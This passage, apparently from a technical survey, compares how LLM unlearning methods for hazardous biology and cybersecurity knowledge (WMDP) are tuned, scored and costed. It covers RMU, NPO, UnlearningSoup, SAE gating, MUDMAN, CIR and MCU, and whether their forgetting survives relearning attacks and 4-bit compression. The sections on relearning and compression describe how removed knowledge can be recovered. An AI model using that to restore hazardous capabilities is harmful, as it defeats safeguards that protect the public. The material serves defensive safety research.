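A third run with 27% on WMDP-Bio and 55% on MMLU would replace Run B on the frontier and raise the area by 0.24, to 0.87. Because trying one more setting can improve a method's score this much, areas are comparable only if the searches were about equally thorough.

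Averaged over the tasks, with TOFU's three sizes counted as one, PINT's area was 0.95 and the best baseline's was at most 0.90. PINT was the best method or within 1% of it on six of the eight tasks. The average is weak evidence about unlearning hazardous knowledge, because the two WMDP tasks make up only a third of it and the widest gap was on the poisoned data. On that data, PINT removed all detectable traces and kept 91% of the original utility, against 63% for the best baseline. The paper's opening chart also exaggerates the differences between methods, because each scale is set so that the worst method scores 0 and the best scores 1.

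The searches were unequal in what they covered. Shkabrii and colleagues started from published settings, widened each range until it ran from almost no effect to full forgetting, and added values where results changed sharply. On WMDP, this is what they varied:

| Method | Settings searched on WMDP |
|---|---|
| GA | Learning rate |
| GradDiff | Learning rate |
| RMU | Learning rate, steering coefficient; on biology also the retain weight |
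| UNDIAL | Learning rate, size of the logit reduction, type of retain loss |
| NPO | Learning rate, β, retain weight, type of retain loss |
| SimNPO | Learning rate, β, margin, forget weight, retain weight |
| PINT | Learning rate, forget weight |

GradDiff's retain weight was not tuned, even though the balance between forgetting and retaining is most of what separates GradDiff from GA. RMU always used layer 7, which is sensible for Zephyr-7B, but the choice of layer is one of the settings that matter most for RMU, and it was not tuned either. But PINT had only two settings to search, so a larger grid can't explain its result.

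The study also trained on WMDP's own retain sets of general biology papers and benign code, whereas Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text. RMU's frontier in this study may therefore differ from earlier results for reasons unrelated to PINT.

An area also counts levels of forgetting too low to be acceptable as a safeguard. Suppose one method keeps all of its MMLU accuracy but can't bring WMDP-Bio below 33%, while another lowers it to 25% but scores 51% on MMLU. With the starting scores above, their areas are about 0.80 and 0.78, so the first looks slightly better even though only the second removes the measurable knowledge. For hazardous knowledge, the right-hand end of the frontier matters more than the frontier's average.

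A frontier still depends on how forgetting is measured. Shkabrii and colleagues used two measures on MUSE's news articles. When success meant that the model no longer reproduced the articles word for word, PINT matched a retrained model while keeping 91% of its utility, GA 83% and RMU 68%. When success meant that the model could no longer answer questions about the articles, every method lost at least a third of its utility before succeeding.

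Shkabrii and colleagues also tested PINT, but no other method, on a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-3-70B. After unlearning, the model scored 27.6% on WMDP-Cyber, averaged over three seeds with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, with almost no drop in its MMLU score. This is useful evidence that unlearning can work at ten times the usual size, but RMU or a well-tuned NPO might do just as well on that model.

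### Comparing forgetting at equal utility

Another way to compare two methods is to bring their models to the same utility and then compare only their forgetting. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea in an evaluation framework called Unlearning with Control. As Fan and colleagues describe it, the framework uses extraction strength as its main metric for comparing and calibrating methods. For example, a model that needs the first 30 tokens of a 100-token answer to complete the rest scores 0.7 on this metric.

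The adjustment can be as simple as blending the unlearned model's weights with the original ones until enough utility returns. To see what it does to a comparison, take the two biology runs by Pal and colleagues again. NPO forgot 4.6 points more than RMU and lost 5.3 points more on MMLU, so neither run is better on both counts. To match RMU's MMLU score of 57.5%, NPO would have to give up all but 1.0 of the 6.3 points it lost. If both scores moved back towards the original model in a straight line, NPO's biology accuracy would return to

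64.7 − (1.0/6.3) × 38.8 ≈ 58.5%

against RMU's 30.5%. What looked like a close contest becomes a clear win for RMU. The straight line is a crude assumption, and a real blend, or an NPO run tuned for high utility in the first place, could do much better. But the calculation shows why an unmatched comparison can hide a large difference.

The result of a comparison also depends on the MMLU score at which the models are matched. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* matched its methods near 35% on MMLU, a loss of 10 points, and found that they differed by only a few points on WMDP. Even GA does fairly well at that level. This comparison is of little use to a developer who can accept a loss of only one or two points, because the method that is best at a 10-point loss may not be the best at a smaller one.

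Extraction strength had the highest overall score, 0.85, when Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics. They trained 30 models with the knowledge in TOFU's forget set and 30 without it, then checked how well each metric separated the two groups. They also tested how reliable the metrics were after compression and retraining. But these tests used memorised answers about invented authors. WMDP tests whether a model can apply what it learned from papers and code, which it may be able to do without reciting any of them. For WMDP, the same matching procedure would need to use accuracy on the questions, or a score for open answers, instead of extraction strength.

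### Lucky runs and unequal effort

Most WMDP experiments use the same questions to choose settings and to report results. The benchmark has no separate tuning set, so part of the best run's score is due to luck, and that part grows with the number of runs a group tries.

As a rough calculation, suppose all the settings tried for a method are equally good, and WMDP-Bio results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as they did for RMU in the 30-text runs by Pal and colleagues. If the variation is normally distributed, the best of several runs will beat the true level by the following amounts on average.

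| Runs tried | Expected advantage of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.8 points |
| 27 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points |

If a group tries 100 settings for its own method and 10 for an equally good baseline, its method will appear about 1.7 points better. This bias is small compared with the gaps between families of methods, but it is as large as many of the differences papers report between similar methods. The total advantage can be much larger in practice, because some settings are better than others and a wider search also finds truly better ones. Dorna and colleagues point out that tuning can significantly improve even simple baselines.

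Giving every method the same number of runs favours methods with few settings. With 27 runs, a researcher can try 27 learning rates for GA, or every combination of three values for three settings, but not every combination of even two values for SimNPO's five settings. That may be reasonable, since a developer would face the same problem, but the comparison then measures how easy a method is to tune as well as how good it can be. Giving every method the same computing time would instead allow more runs for faster methods. On WMDP-Cyber, Shkabrii and colleagues took about 45 minutes on two A100 GPUs to train and evaluate one NPO model, but 23 minutes for an RMU model, so the same time allows almost twice as many RMU runs.

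Even identical search ranges can favour one method. *Simplicity Prevails* searched β from 0.05 to 7.5 for both NPO and SimNPO. NPO's gradient fades sooner on long texts, so its useful values of β on WMDP may lie below that range, a problem SimNPO doesn't have.

A setting can score well because it happens to suit the test questions or because of a lucky random seed, and these need different checks. Researchers can check for the first by tuning on half of WMDP and reporting the score on the other half. With about 640 biology questions in each half, a score near 25% would have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. To check for a lucky seed, they have to repeat the winning setting with new seeds, because a model that got lucky in training may do well on both halves.

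Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from the WMDP benchmark because they contained sensitive information, and kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B each scored about as well on these questions as on WMDP-Bio, both before and after unlearning with CUT. With so few questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the comparison would miss a small bias from tuning on the public questions. It does rule out that most of CUT's 36-point drop on Zephyr-7B came from settings that happened to suit the public questions.

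## Ways to reduce the cost of tuning

Tuning takes a lot of compute because each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of runs, and every run trains a model with billions of weights. Some remedies reduce the compute needed for the search but leave the unlearning method just as sensitive. Others try to make the result depend less on the hyperparameters, which would also help when applying the method to a new model or subject.

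### What a small grid costs

A grid with three learning rates, three retain weights and three values of one coefficient, such as NPO's β, has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The totals in *UnlearningSoup* give an idea of the price. With GradDiff on Zephyr-7B and WMDP, six training runs and six evaluations took 6.72 GPU-hours on A100s, while two training runs and six evaluations took 2.49. The four extra runs therefore cost 4.23 GPU-hours, or 1.06 each, which leaves about 0.06 for an evaluation. The whole grid comes to

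27 × (1.06 + 0.06) ≈ 30 GPU-hours

The same calculation gives about 34 for NPO, which also has to run a frozen copy of the original model.

| Search with GradDiff's cost per run | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three settings, three values each, one setting at a time | 7 | 8 |
| Three settings, three values each, full grid | 27 | 30 |
| The same grid with three random seeds | 81 | 91 |
| Three settings, five values each, full grid | 125 | 140 |

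Most research groups can afford 30 GPU-hours, but these runs lasted only 125 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same grid on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 300 GPU-hours.

Changing one setting at a time is the obvious way to reduce the number of runs, since it takes only one run at a starting point and two more for each setting. It works well only if the best value of one setting doesn't depend on the others, but in unlearning it usually does. For example, a higher steering coefficient in RMU requires a new retain weight, and a larger batch requires a new learning rate.

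### Short trials first, then the learning rate

A staged search chooses a method's coefficients using short runs or a smaller model, then searches the learning rate again at full scale. In the example above, testing nine combinations of retain weight and coefficient at a fifth of the usual run length, followed by three full runs at different learning rates, would take about 6 GPU-hours instead of 30.

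Methods with many coefficients have the most to gain from this. ATWU, which *Learning What to Forget* tests on TOFU and RWKU, multiplies the forget loss on each token by a score between 0 and 1. A small linear model, trained during unlearning, computes the score from the token's activation. The score should be high for tokens that the language model can forget without conflicting with the retain loss. In addition to the usual hyperparameters, ATWU requires a target for the average score, a weight for the penalty on missing that target, and a weight for the penalty on scores that are close to neither 0 nor 1.

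The learning rate is best tuned in full-length runs. Short trials favor high rates, since only a high rate can produce much forgetting in a few steps, but the same rate could take a full run well past the useful stopping point. Warm-up also distorts short trials. On WMDP, *UnlearningSoup* raises the learning rate gradually over the first 25 of its 125 steps, so a 25-step trial with that schedule would be all warm-up and would average about half the peak rate.

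Some coefficients are hard to judge from a short trial. NPO runs with different values of β look nearly the same in the first steps, before the push away from the forget data starts to weaken. The retain weight is easier to judge this way, provided the trial lasts long enough for damage to general capabilities to appear. For RMU, part of the search needs no training because Adaptive RMU sets the length of the target vector from the original model's activations, but its multiplier still has to be tuned.

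Tuning a smaller model is a poor substitute for tuning the larger one if good settings don't carry over between them. *UnlearningSoup* reports that the best settings transfer poorly between datasets and between models. Its search took up to seven runs for one combination of model and dataset, and changing either required another six. On TOFU, Qwen2.5-1.5B over-forgot more than Llama-3.2-1B under the same settings. Even so, searches on WMDP and MUSE were generally quicker when they started from settings selected on TOFU than when they started from nothing. Settings from an earlier search are therefore useful for centring the next grid, but that grid still has to be searched.

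Staged search reduces the compute needed for most trials and the number of full-length runs. It does not make the final model less sensitive to its settings, and a setting that the short trials wrongly reject never gets a full-length test.

### Blending two runs with the original model

UnlearningSoup replaces some training runs with weighted averages of existing models. Testing an average takes much less compute than testing a new hyperparameter setting, because averaging the weights of two models takes seconds, while one training run in the GradDiff example uses as much compute as 17 evaluations.

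The first of its two procedures, EfficientSoup, needs the original model and two unlearned ones. In the main experiments, both unlearned models had the recommended settings and differed only in their random seeds.

1. The program evaluates both unlearned models and takes the better one, θ₁. It then tests blends (1 − t)·θ₀ + t·θ₁, where θ₀ is the original model and t lies between 0 and 1.
2. It narrows the range of t in the manner of a binary search, always keeping the best blend found so far.
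3. It repeats the search between that blend and the second unlearned model, θ₂.

Moving back towards the original model undoes part of the unlearning, much like using a lower learning rate or fewer steps. The theory in *UnlearningSoup* shows when this helps, assuming that, near a good model, the error grows with the square of the distance from the ideal model. Distance here means the effect on the evaluation score. In the invented example below, the ideal model lies one unit from the original, so the original has a squared error of 1. Each run has moved some distance towards the ideal and some distance sideways, and the sideways movement only adds error.

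| Invented run | Distance towards the ideal | Distance sideways | Squared error of the run | Best t | Squared error of the best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes too far | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Stops short | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Collapses | 0.2 | 3 | 9.64 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Blending repairs the run that unlearned too much. It doesn't help the run that unlearned too little, because a blend can't have more forgetting than the models it combines. For the collapsed run, undoing the damage also undoes the forgetting, so the best blend is almost the original model. Blending therefore works only if at least one starting run already has roughly suitable settings.

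The second stage helps if the two unlearned models have different errors. Under the same assumption, averaging two equally good models halves the squared error if their errors are uncorrelated, but does not reduce it if their errors are identical.

EfficientSoup needs only a few steps of binary search. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, its deviation score (lower is better) was 46.3 at a search depth of 2, 29.0 at depth 3 and 25.2 at depth 4. The choice of starting pair mattered less, with final scores between 24.9 and 28.4 for pairs that differed in seed, learning rate or loss weight. However, the learning rates and weights in those pairs differed only by a factor of two, so the test doesn't show that EfficientSoup can recover from a badly chosen setting.

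### Averaging the runs from a finished search

PerformanceSoup, the second procedure, is for someone who has already trained several models. It gives each model i a score P_i, which is 1 minus its deviation score expressed as a fraction, and ranks the models by it. Starting with the best, it adds one model at a time to an average with weights

w_i = P_i / (sum of P over the models in the average)

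The method keeps a new model only if the weighted average scores at least as well as before. For example, two models with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 get weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If a third model with a score of 0.2 is added, the weights become 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15.

The acceptance test for each new model seems to matter more than the weighting. In an experiment with GradDiff on Qwen2.5-7B and TOFU, averaging all the candidates equally gave a deviation score of 80.1. Adding the acceptance test while keeping equal weights reduced the score to 46.7, and switching to score-based weights reduced it further to 42.6.

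### Results on WMDP

*UnlearningSoup* tested both procedures on Zephyr-7B with seven unlearning methods. The table shows four of them. Forget accuracy combines the biology and cybersecurity scores. (The paper describes it once as a harmonic mean and once as a root mean square, but only the harmonic mean fits the starting value of 52.8%.)

| Method | Selection | Forget accuracy | MMLU | GPU-hours |
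|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 52.8% | 58.5% | – |
| GradDiff | Best of six runs | 27.0% | 44.4% | 6.7 |
| GradDiff | EfficientSoup | 26.0% | 49.3% | 2.5 |
| GradDiff | PerformanceSoup | 26.9% | 46.2% | 7.0 |
| NPO | Best of six runs | 28.6% | 50.1% | 7.6 |
| NPO | EfficientSoup | 27.4% | 51.2% | 2.8 |
| NPO | PerformanceSoup | 28.6% | 51.3% | 7.9 |
| SimNPO | Best of six runs | 29.0% | 50.5% | 7.0 |
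| SimNPO | EfficientSoup | 28.2% | 51.8% | 2.6 |
| SimNPO | PerformanceSoup | 28.4% | 51.4% | 7.3 |
| WGA | Best of six runs | 27.7% | 51.0% | 6.7 |
| WGA | EfficientSoup | 26.4% | 53.7% | 2.5 |
| WGA | PerformanceSoup | 27.6% | 52.4% | 7.0 |

For GradDiff, EfficientSoup lowered forget accuracy by one point, raised MMLU by almost five points and used 63% fewer GPU-hours. GradDiff tends to unlearn too aggressively, so it had the most to gain from milder unlearning. NPO's gains of about a point on each measure are within the usual variation between runs. But EfficientSoup improved both measures for all seven methods, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

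The 63% saving is relative to a search of only six runs. *UnlearningSoup* lists three learning rates, three loss weights and three values for each of two exponents for SatImp, which would make 81 combinations before counting seeds. A wider search might have found better models than the blends, but it would have used much more compute. The WMDP searches also started from settings selected on TOFU, and the GPU-hours don't include that earlier work.

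A more efficient search can't make up for an unsuitable forget loss either. In *UnlearningSoup*, the best blend of any method scored 54.1% on MMLU, a drop of 4.4 points. The paper did not compare against RMU, which lost about one point in the runs by Pal and colleagues and by Dang and colleagues.

EfficientSoup needs fewer training runs and makes the result depend less on learning rate and run length, because a developer can adjust the strength of unlearning after training. It helps much less with settings that determine which knowledge the model loses, such as the layer or the retain set. PerformanceSoup saves no runs and adds 4% to 5% more computation on WMDP, but it produces a slightly better model from runs the developer has already completed.

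Both procedures need a score to compare models, because the training loss doesn't show which one is best. On TOFU they can use extraction strength, but WMDP has no similarly quick measure, so each blend needs a full evaluation.

### Gating on sparse-autoencoder features

Another approach is to use a method that tolerates imprecise settings. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) claim in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* that Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG) is such a method. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Like GUARD-IT, DSG intervenes while the language model runs, without changing its weights.

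1. For each feature, the program compares the average squared activation on forget texts with that on retain texts. From the features with the highest ratios, it selects the 10 to 30 that are most active on forget texts.
2. It measures the share of tokens in each retain text that activate any selected feature, and sets a threshold at the 95th percentile of these shares.
3. When a query exceeds the threshold, DSG sets the selected features to −c at every token, where c is called the clamp strength. Other queries pass through unchanged.

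Muhamed and colleagues tested all 48 combinations of two cut-offs for the feature ratio, three numbers of features and eight clamp strengths from 10 to 500. They used one model, Gemma-2-2B, with one autoencoder at layer 3. With 10 or 20 features, biology accuracy fell close to its lowest level by a clamp strength of 25 and was stable from 100 to 500, while MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% of its original value.

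The gate probably explains this stability. Once the clamp is strong enough to spoil the answer to a hazardous query, strengthening it further changes little, and it can't affect queries that the gate lets through. When Muhamed and colleagues removed the gate and clamped features wherever they were active, large values of c reduced MMLU accuracy.

Other settings still matter. Raising the threshold above the 95th percentile let more hazardous questions through, and lowering it below the 90th harmed general knowledge. With 30 features, strong clamping also began to reduce MMLU scores. The best configuration used 20 features for biology and 30 for cybersecurity, with different ratio cut-offs, although Muhamed and colleagues say that the settings transfer across datasets. Without retain texts to calibrate the gate, the best threshold was 60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity, so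 the percentile rule seems to spare users from choosing a separate threshold for each subject.

The comparison with gradient-based methods is weaker than the evidence about c. The claim comes from the paper that introduced DSG. Its experiments kept the learning rate fixed for both RMU and NPO, so they did not measure sensitivity to the setting that every gradient-based method shares. Its main plot also leaves out every run that scored 95% or less on MMLU, so it does not show how often each method collapsed.

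For each method, they then chose the setting with the lowest WMDP score among those that kept at least 99% of MMLU accuracy. On biology questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the options, DSG scored 29.6%, RMU 50.0% and NPO 98.0%. NPO had removed very little of this knowledge, but they tried only β = 0.1 and β = 1, which may both be too high for long passages.

DSG seems to remove most of the dependence on one setting, the clamp strength. Each trial also takes little compute because it requires no gradients. But a developer needs a good autoencoder for the model, has to choose its layer and the gate's threshold, and must keep the weights private, as with GUARD-IT.

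## Whether well-tuned settings survive further training and compression

Most of the searches described so far score a model immediately after unlearning. A company may then fine-tune the model for a new product or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and either step can bring back the removed knowledge. The settings with the best WMDP and MMLU scores do not always produce lasting forgetting, so a developer who needs durable removal has to include durability in the score.

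### Hidden knowledge

A model with accuracy near 25% picks the right letter no more often than chance, but the facts may still be in its weights. Unlearning might only have damaged something the model needs to use them, such as its representation of basic biology. Researchers check for this by retraining the unlearned model on some facts from the subject and testing it on others. The retraining texts don't contain the tested answers, so a rise in accuracy (relearning) suggests that the model had kept the tested facts.

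*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports this test on Llama-3.1-8B for several values of K, a coefficient that sets how many common directions its method leaves out of the forget loss.

| K | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio after relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.3% | 36.7% | 64.6% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 24.3% | 64.7% |
| 8 | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |
| 16 | 24.8% | 25.0% | 64.6% |
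| 32 | 25.6% | 24.2% | 64.7% |

MMLU accuracy is almost the same in all five rows, so someone who looked only at the scores after unlearning would probably choose K = 2, which has by far the highest accuracy after relearning. The evidence is weak because the test covers only a fifth of the facts. If that means a fifth of the 144 biology questions, or about 29, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 8 points. The sweep suggests that settings can rank differently before and after relearning, but it can't identify the best K.

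### A search scored after relearning

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* selects hyperparameters by how well unlearning survives retraining. For each method, the researchers ran hundreds of trials with Optuna, a program that automates hyperparameter searches. In each trial, they applied unlearning to a model, retrained it in a fixed way, and only then measured how much it had forgotten. Each stage used the same amount of compute in every trial, so no method could gain an advantage by training longer. They also checked that the best values didn't lie at the edge of the ranges searched.

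MUDMAN takes its unlearning gradient from a copy of the model that it keeps training on the forget set. The idea is to reach knowledge that ordinary unlearning would leave dormant. It divides this gradient, g_u, by its overall length, then updates a weight only where g_u has the same sign as the retain gradient g_r:

change in weight = −η·g_u/‖g_u‖ where sign(g_u) = sign(g_r), and 0 elsewhere

The signs agree for about half the weights, and changing only those should lower the unlearning loss without raising the retain loss.

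The researchers added the division by length, called gradient normalisation, because the gradients shrank late in the run and unlearning slowed down. They found that it also made the method easier to tune. They tested this on a 14-million-parameter model that had to forget how to write Python, running 600 trials with normalisation and 600 without. After relearning, the average prediction loss on Python was 4.80 without normalisation and 8.51 with it, which lowers a typical token's probability from about 0.8% to 0.02%.

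Normalising NPO's gradient would restore it to full size as it fades, removing much of NPO's protection against over-forgetting. The coefficient β would then affect only the relative weight of each forget text in the update. MUDMAN can use updates of constant size because it has the sign check and a separate limit on damage.

For WMDP-Bio, the researchers used Llama-3.2-1B and ran 300 trials per search, which took about 20 hours on one GPU. They tuned only the unlearning and retain learning rates, and allowed MMLU accuracy (excluding biology and health questions) to fall by at most one point. With no unlearning, the model scored 43.5% after the same retraining. MUDMAN scored lower than both this baseline and a simplified version of TAR, an earlier method that also simulates relearning. Removing any of MUDMAN's three parts made the result worse. The paper shows the methods' scores only in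 a bar chart. Each score is an average over the last 60 valid trials, which reduces the advantage of a lucky run.

The improvement was modest. In the discussion of *Unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*, a blog post about this work, one of MUDMAN's developers called the drop in accuracy "underwhelming". The developer blamed the method's low selectivity and the small overlap between WMDP and the forget set, which consisted of general molecular biology texts. Tuning two learning rates can't correct either problem.

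### Stopping before general damage

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked for a sign during unlearning that forgetting would last. They applied the same retraining after each of 50 unlearning runs. Retraining did not restore the accuracy lost before the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, but it restored most of the accuracy lost after that point. Unlearning steps past this threshold damaged general ability and added little lasting forgetting.

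This suggests a simple stopping rule, but the figure of 0.1% may not carry over to other models. Sondej and Yang found by trial and error that it was the highest limit at which the pattern held. Many methods also cause almost no forgetting within this limit. When Sondej and Yang tuned GradDiff and the representation-based method Circuit Breakers under it, WMDP accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

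They explain that unlearning usually changes representations shared by many texts. Suppose a forget text sends activation a into a weight matrix, and the gradient at the matrix's output is g. A plain gradient step with learning rate η changes the matrix by −η·g·aᵀ. For another text with activation b, this changes the output by −η·(a·b)·g, so the side effect depends on how much a and b overlap.

In an invented example, a = (3, 1, 0) represents the target text and b = (3, 0, 1) represents another text, where the first component is common to all texts. Then a·a = 10 and a·b = 9, so the update changes the other text 90% as much as the target. If the program removes the common component from a before computing the update, a becomes (0, 1, 0). The update then leaves the other text unchanged but moves the target only a tenth as far, so the learning rate has to be tuned again.

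CIR uses principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, to find common components in the activations and gradients, and then removes them. Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, but results were similar between 12 and 48, so these two settings need little tuning. They also gave every unlearning update a fixed length, which acts as the learning rate and still has to be chosen.

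Shared components could also explain relearning. Damage to a shared component affects every text in the subject, so retraining on other facts can repair it. Sondej and Yang report that CIR's lasting reduction in accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B was over 30 times that of Circuit Breakers. The multiple is large partly because the lasting reduction from Circuit Breakers was close to zero. The methods also had different limits, 0.1% for CIR and 3% for the baselines.

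### Unlearning along minor components

Minor component unlearning (MCU), the method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applies a similar idea to the forget loss. Before computing the loss, the program removes the average activation and the K − 1 directions of greatest variation. A simplified model of training predicts that retraining restores a share of roughly

1 − exp(−k·σ²·T)

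of the change along a direction, where σ² is the variance of activations along it, T is the amount of retraining and k is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, retraining that restores 99% of the change along the first restores only about 4.5% along the second.

The paper combines MCU and CIR with two forget losses, RMU's and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of feed-forward blocks to be perpendicular to their original values. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity subset, 64.0% on the biology subset and 65.1% on MMLU.

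| Method | Subject | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Cyber | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + CIR | Cyber | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | Cyber | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | Cyber | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| RMU + CIR | Biology | 27.9% | 47.6% | 63.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | Biology | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | Biology | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

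After unlearning, RMU with CIR scores 28.0% on cybersecurity and the full method scores 22.8% on biology, so both look successful. Relearning raises the score for RMU with CIR to 50.5%, but the score for the full method only to 26.4%. These two results use different subsets of questions, but the full method also ends about 20 points lower when the two are compared on the same subject.

Most of this advantage comes from replacing RMU's loss with MLP Breaking. Adding MCU lowers the final score by another 5.6 points on cybersecurity and 3.3 on biology, which is small for a test with so few questions. RMU on its own lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, compared with about one point in earlier runs on Zephyr-7B, so its settings may have been poor for this model.

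Accuracy after relearning is a better target for tuning than the rise during relearning, because a model that had never unlearned anything might show no rise at all. Cybersecurity accuracy rose by 11.6 points, from 31.7% to 43.3%, for RMU with both CIR and MCU. It rose by 17.0 points for MLP Breaking with CIR, but ended 6 points lower than for RMU.

### The choice of optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, compared Adam with less precise alternatives, including a zeroth-order optimizer, which estimates the gradient without computing it. For a loss f and weights x, it tries a small random change u of size μ in both directions:

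estimate = [f(x + μu) − f(x − μu)]/(2μ) · u

The program averages this estimate over several random directions. On average, following the estimate lowers the loss across a neighbourhood of x, so the optimizer favours models whose forgetting survives small changes to the weights. But the estimate is noisy, which makes unlearning less accurate.

Lang and colleagues tested RMU and NPO on WMDP-Bio with Zephyr-7B. The zeroth-order optimizer looked worse than the others before relearning but did better than Adam afterward, so a search based only on the results before relearning would have rejected it. Their hybrid, which alternates between Adam and zeroth-order steps, did well both before and after relearning, although unlearning with the zeroth-order optimizer alone was more resistant to longer relearning.

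The hybrid adds another setting, the number of steps before it switches optimizers. On MUSE's books, this number made little difference when both optimizers took equally many steps. Giving Adam twice as many steps made forgetting less durable, while giving the zeroth-order optimizer twice as many made the initial forgetting slightly weaker. More durable forgetting didn't reduce utility on TOFU, where NPO's utility score was 53.2 with Adam and 61.5 with the hybrid.

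### Compression to four bits

Compression stores each weight with fewer bits. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 levels within its block, so it is rounded to one of them. If unlearning moved a weight by less than the gap between levels, rounding may return it to its original level. Lang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a higher learning rate helps unlearning survive compression, which makes sense because larger steps move more weights to a new level.

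They also found that unlearning done with 1-bit Adam, which uses only the sign of each update, survived 4-bit compression better on MUSE than unlearning done with ordinary Adam. They attribute this to 1-bit Adam's tolerance of noise. A simpler possibility is that 1-bit Adam moves every weight by the full learning rate at each step, whereas ordinary Adam moves a weight less when its gradient changes sign between steps.

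Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, argue that raising the learning rate can't solve the problem. If unlearning spreads its changes evenly over N weights, they estimate that the largest change per weight is

√(2ε/(N·F))

Here ε is the permitted rise in retain loss, and F measures how sensitive that loss is to a typical weight. For Llama-3.1-8B, with ε = 0.02 and F = 1, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 1/380 of the smallest gap between levels. By this estimate, a learning rate high enough for unlearning to survive compression would do too much general damage. But the value of F is rough, and an F 10,000 times smaller would raise the limit a hundredfold.

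Small weight changes can partly survive quantization, with added noise. If weights lie at random positions between quantization levels, a change of 1% of the gap between levels moves about 1% of them to the next level, and each of those moves by a full gap. The measured results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fit partial survival better than complete reversal.

| Method | WMDP-Bio at full precision | WMDP-Bio at 4 bits | MMLU |
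|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.3% | – | 60.3% |
| GA, all weights | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| GA, three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Gradient ascent (GA) on all weights removed 50 points of biology accuracy, of which the model recovered only 5. Sadhu and colleagues report recoveries of 6 to 7 points for gradient-based methods in their text, but 5.0 and 2.7 for the two GA runs in their table. The all-weights model had also collapsed on MMLU, so it was not a usable result.

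Their own method, MANSU, changes a small part of the network and enlarges any change that is smaller than the estimated gap between quantization levels to match that gap. After compression, its biology accuracy was 39.0%, which is 14 points above chance and about 3 points below NPO's. They didn't compress the original model for comparison, so part of MANSU's further drop could come from compression harming the model in general. Results also varied between models, and on Qwen-3-8B, compression raised SimNPO's WMDP-Cyber accuracy by 13 points.

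### Tuning for durability and utility together

The best stopping point and learning rate depend on which threat the developer expects. Against relearning, Sondej and Yang's results favour stopping early, which also protects utility but limits how much the model forgets. Larger weight changes help unlearning survive compression but are more likely to damage utility. MUDMAN's developer pointed out in the blog discussion that a low unlearning rate gives the retain loss more time to repair damage. However, a low rate also makes training much longer and may leave changes too small to survive rounding.

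*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* tunes for both durability and utility, since its search minimises WMDP accuracy after relearning while limiting general damage. It covers relearning but not compression, on a 1-billion-parameter model. Sadhu and colleagues chose which MANSU model to save using full-precision scores, before compression. Lang and colleagues tested both relearning and compression on MUSE but report only relearning on WMDP. None of these studies describes a WMDP search that optimises for utility and for resistance to both relearning and compression.

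A developer could discard runs that score above a WMDP ceiling or below an MMLU floor, then choose the remaining run with the lowest WMDP accuracy after relearning and compression. In the sweep over K, all five settings pass a 30% WMDP ceiling, and choosing by accuracy after relearning alone would favor K = 32 instead of K = 2. Testing only the runs that pass would take less compute than retraining every model in the search.

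Choosing settings by how well they withstand retraining can still make a method look more durable than it is. A commenter on the MUDMAN post argued that methods that simulate relearning tend to be weak against kinds of retraining they didn't simulate. The developer replied that the approach had seemed fairly general in their experiments, but they hadn't checked this rigorously. Sondej and Yang set aside 20% of their questions for development and report results on the rest, but checking the commenter's concern would also require a final test with a different kind of retraining from the one used in the search.
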